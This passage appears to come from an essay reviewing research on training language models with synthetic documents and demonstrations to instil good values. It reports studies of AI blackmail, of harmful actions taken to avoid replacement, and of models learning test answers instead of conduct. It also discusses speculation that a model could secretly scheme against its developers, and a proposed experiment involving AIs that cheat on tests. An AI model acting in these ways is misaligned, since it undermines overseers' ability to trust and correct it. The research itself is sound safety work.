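Another of their experiments shows how a model can learn the expected answers to a test without changing much otherwise. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the test. This lowered its average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on transcripts that imitated the test barely improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated audit. Training it to advise people about their own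 ethical dilemmas lowered the misbehaviour rate just as much with far less data, and also improved its behaviour in the audit.

That advice came from Claude, which rewrote each draft while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the writing evidently matters a great deal, so a version of the corpus ceiling applies here too. An AI that writes the examples can only show the judgment it already has or can reach by revising with the help of written principles.

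Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of documents from that of demonstrations in *Model Spec Midtraining*. In a small experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical chats expressing those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The same chats taught different values because the documents had given different reasons for the preferences.

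They then used documents about how an AI should regard its own replacement, which drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Combined with fine-tuning on simple conversations, these documents cut harmful actions in office-email scenarios from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Documents alone did much worse than the combination. With enough fine-tuning data, however, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero without any documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

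These scenarios involve tools and long contexts, which the fine-tuning did not include, so Li and colleagues' results are better evidence about conduct than answers to a questionnaire would be. But the scenarios are still staged temptations of a well-known type, and a model could produce the same results by learning how a story about a tempted AI ought to end.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports more mixed results. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a world where Gemini has certain good traits. Early versions of the model could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Weeks of attempts failed, some severely damaging the model's abilities, before training on the documents improved behaviour on most but not all of the tests. Training on example chats worked more reliably, but one batch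 of reasonable examples, in which the model asked users to clarify vague requests, taught it to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between knowledge and conduct. Models that recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less. But their models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. Such a model has learned facts about a good character without fully treating them as facts about itself.

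### Comments in the margins, and a marked bad mode

Other groups have changed what the model learns from ordinary text instead of adding new scenarios. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a language model to add short moral reflections, written in the voice of the intended assistant, to 10% of the corpus. The language model was told to discuss the values at stake without summarising the text, and to write one short sentence when nothing was at stake. In an early test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, attempts to bypass the safeguards succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, 63% less often than without the reflections.

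One reader pointed out that test scores were already close to their limit and that the advantage of starting early was not statistically clear. The researchers largely agreed. Their full paper, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, reports that adding reflections only at the end made models follow the constitution less well. Adding documents late did work in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, so the right timing may depend on what developers add.

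A follow-up by members of the same group as Tice addresses the failure to prevent broad misalignment. According to Young, one of the researchers, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that behave well except in a special mode, marked by a new token. This resembles inoculation prompting, because later bad examples can then count as evidence about the mode instead of the assistant. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on risky advice, one such model misbehaved 21% of the time on similar questions and 17% on unrelated ones, compared with 49% and 41% without the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others.

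### Whether a model could resent the documents

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model will recognize the documents as fakes, because they describe events that appear nowhere else in the corpus and read like AI writing. The model might then base its assistant on the familiar story of a child who rebels after discovering that their parents hid the world from them. Such an assistant might scheme against its developers, and would be hard to detect if it had learned to hide its distrust.

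The essay presents this as speculation, and a critic replied that no experiment supports it. The critic also thought a model would be more likely to resent later training if it had started without good values. Another reader doubted that a model would single out these documents when developers use synthetic text for so many purposes. The essay's author answered that stories about AI make claims about the world, unlike practice problems.

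Both sides agreed on the easy precaution of telling the model during training that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. This seems right even if the danger is small. Anthropic's stories were clearly fictional, so the documents don't need to deceive anyone to work. A reader also suggested giving more weight to real documents that might make a model cooperative, though there may not be enough of them.

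### An experiment to separate dispositions from answers

In all of these studies, the AI characters who act well also give admirable reasons or approved answers. To find out whether a model learns the conduct or the talk, researchers could write documents that separate the two. In one set, AIs would discuss ethics well but secretly cut corners during long tasks. In another, they would never mention ethics, but would report their own mistakes and not tamper with the tests for their code. A control set would describe AIs doing the same tasks without showing whether they were honest.

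Researchers would train otherwise identical models on each set of documents, then give them all the same reinforcement learning, including some tasks that reward cheating. They would measure the models' answers to a questionnaire and their conduct in long, ordinary jobs with no staged temptation or sign of a test. If the documents shape dispositions, the models trained on documents about honest work should cheat less in those jobs, even if their questionnaire answers are unremarkable. If the documents mainly teach expected answers, the models trained on documents about AIs that talk well should score better on the questionnaire, and the groups should behave alike in the jobs.

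The result would be easier to interpret if the documents taught a value that developers don't usually train for, because ordinary post-training would be less likely to have taught the model the desired answers already. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals partly for this reason in *Alignment midtraining for animals*.

The difference in reinforcement learning may matter most. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks targeted harmlessness. They do not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns rewards. OpenAI used tasks that rewarded correct solutions, and found no reliable benefit outside the questionnaire. The two experiments also used different documents and models, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

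Geodesic Research, which ran the original experiment, now accepts that adding such documents is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when companies then apply their full post-training. It has begun training large models with different starting points with reinforcement learning on agent tasks, to see which stay aligned. O'Brien, one of the original researchers, still thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most pressing risk.
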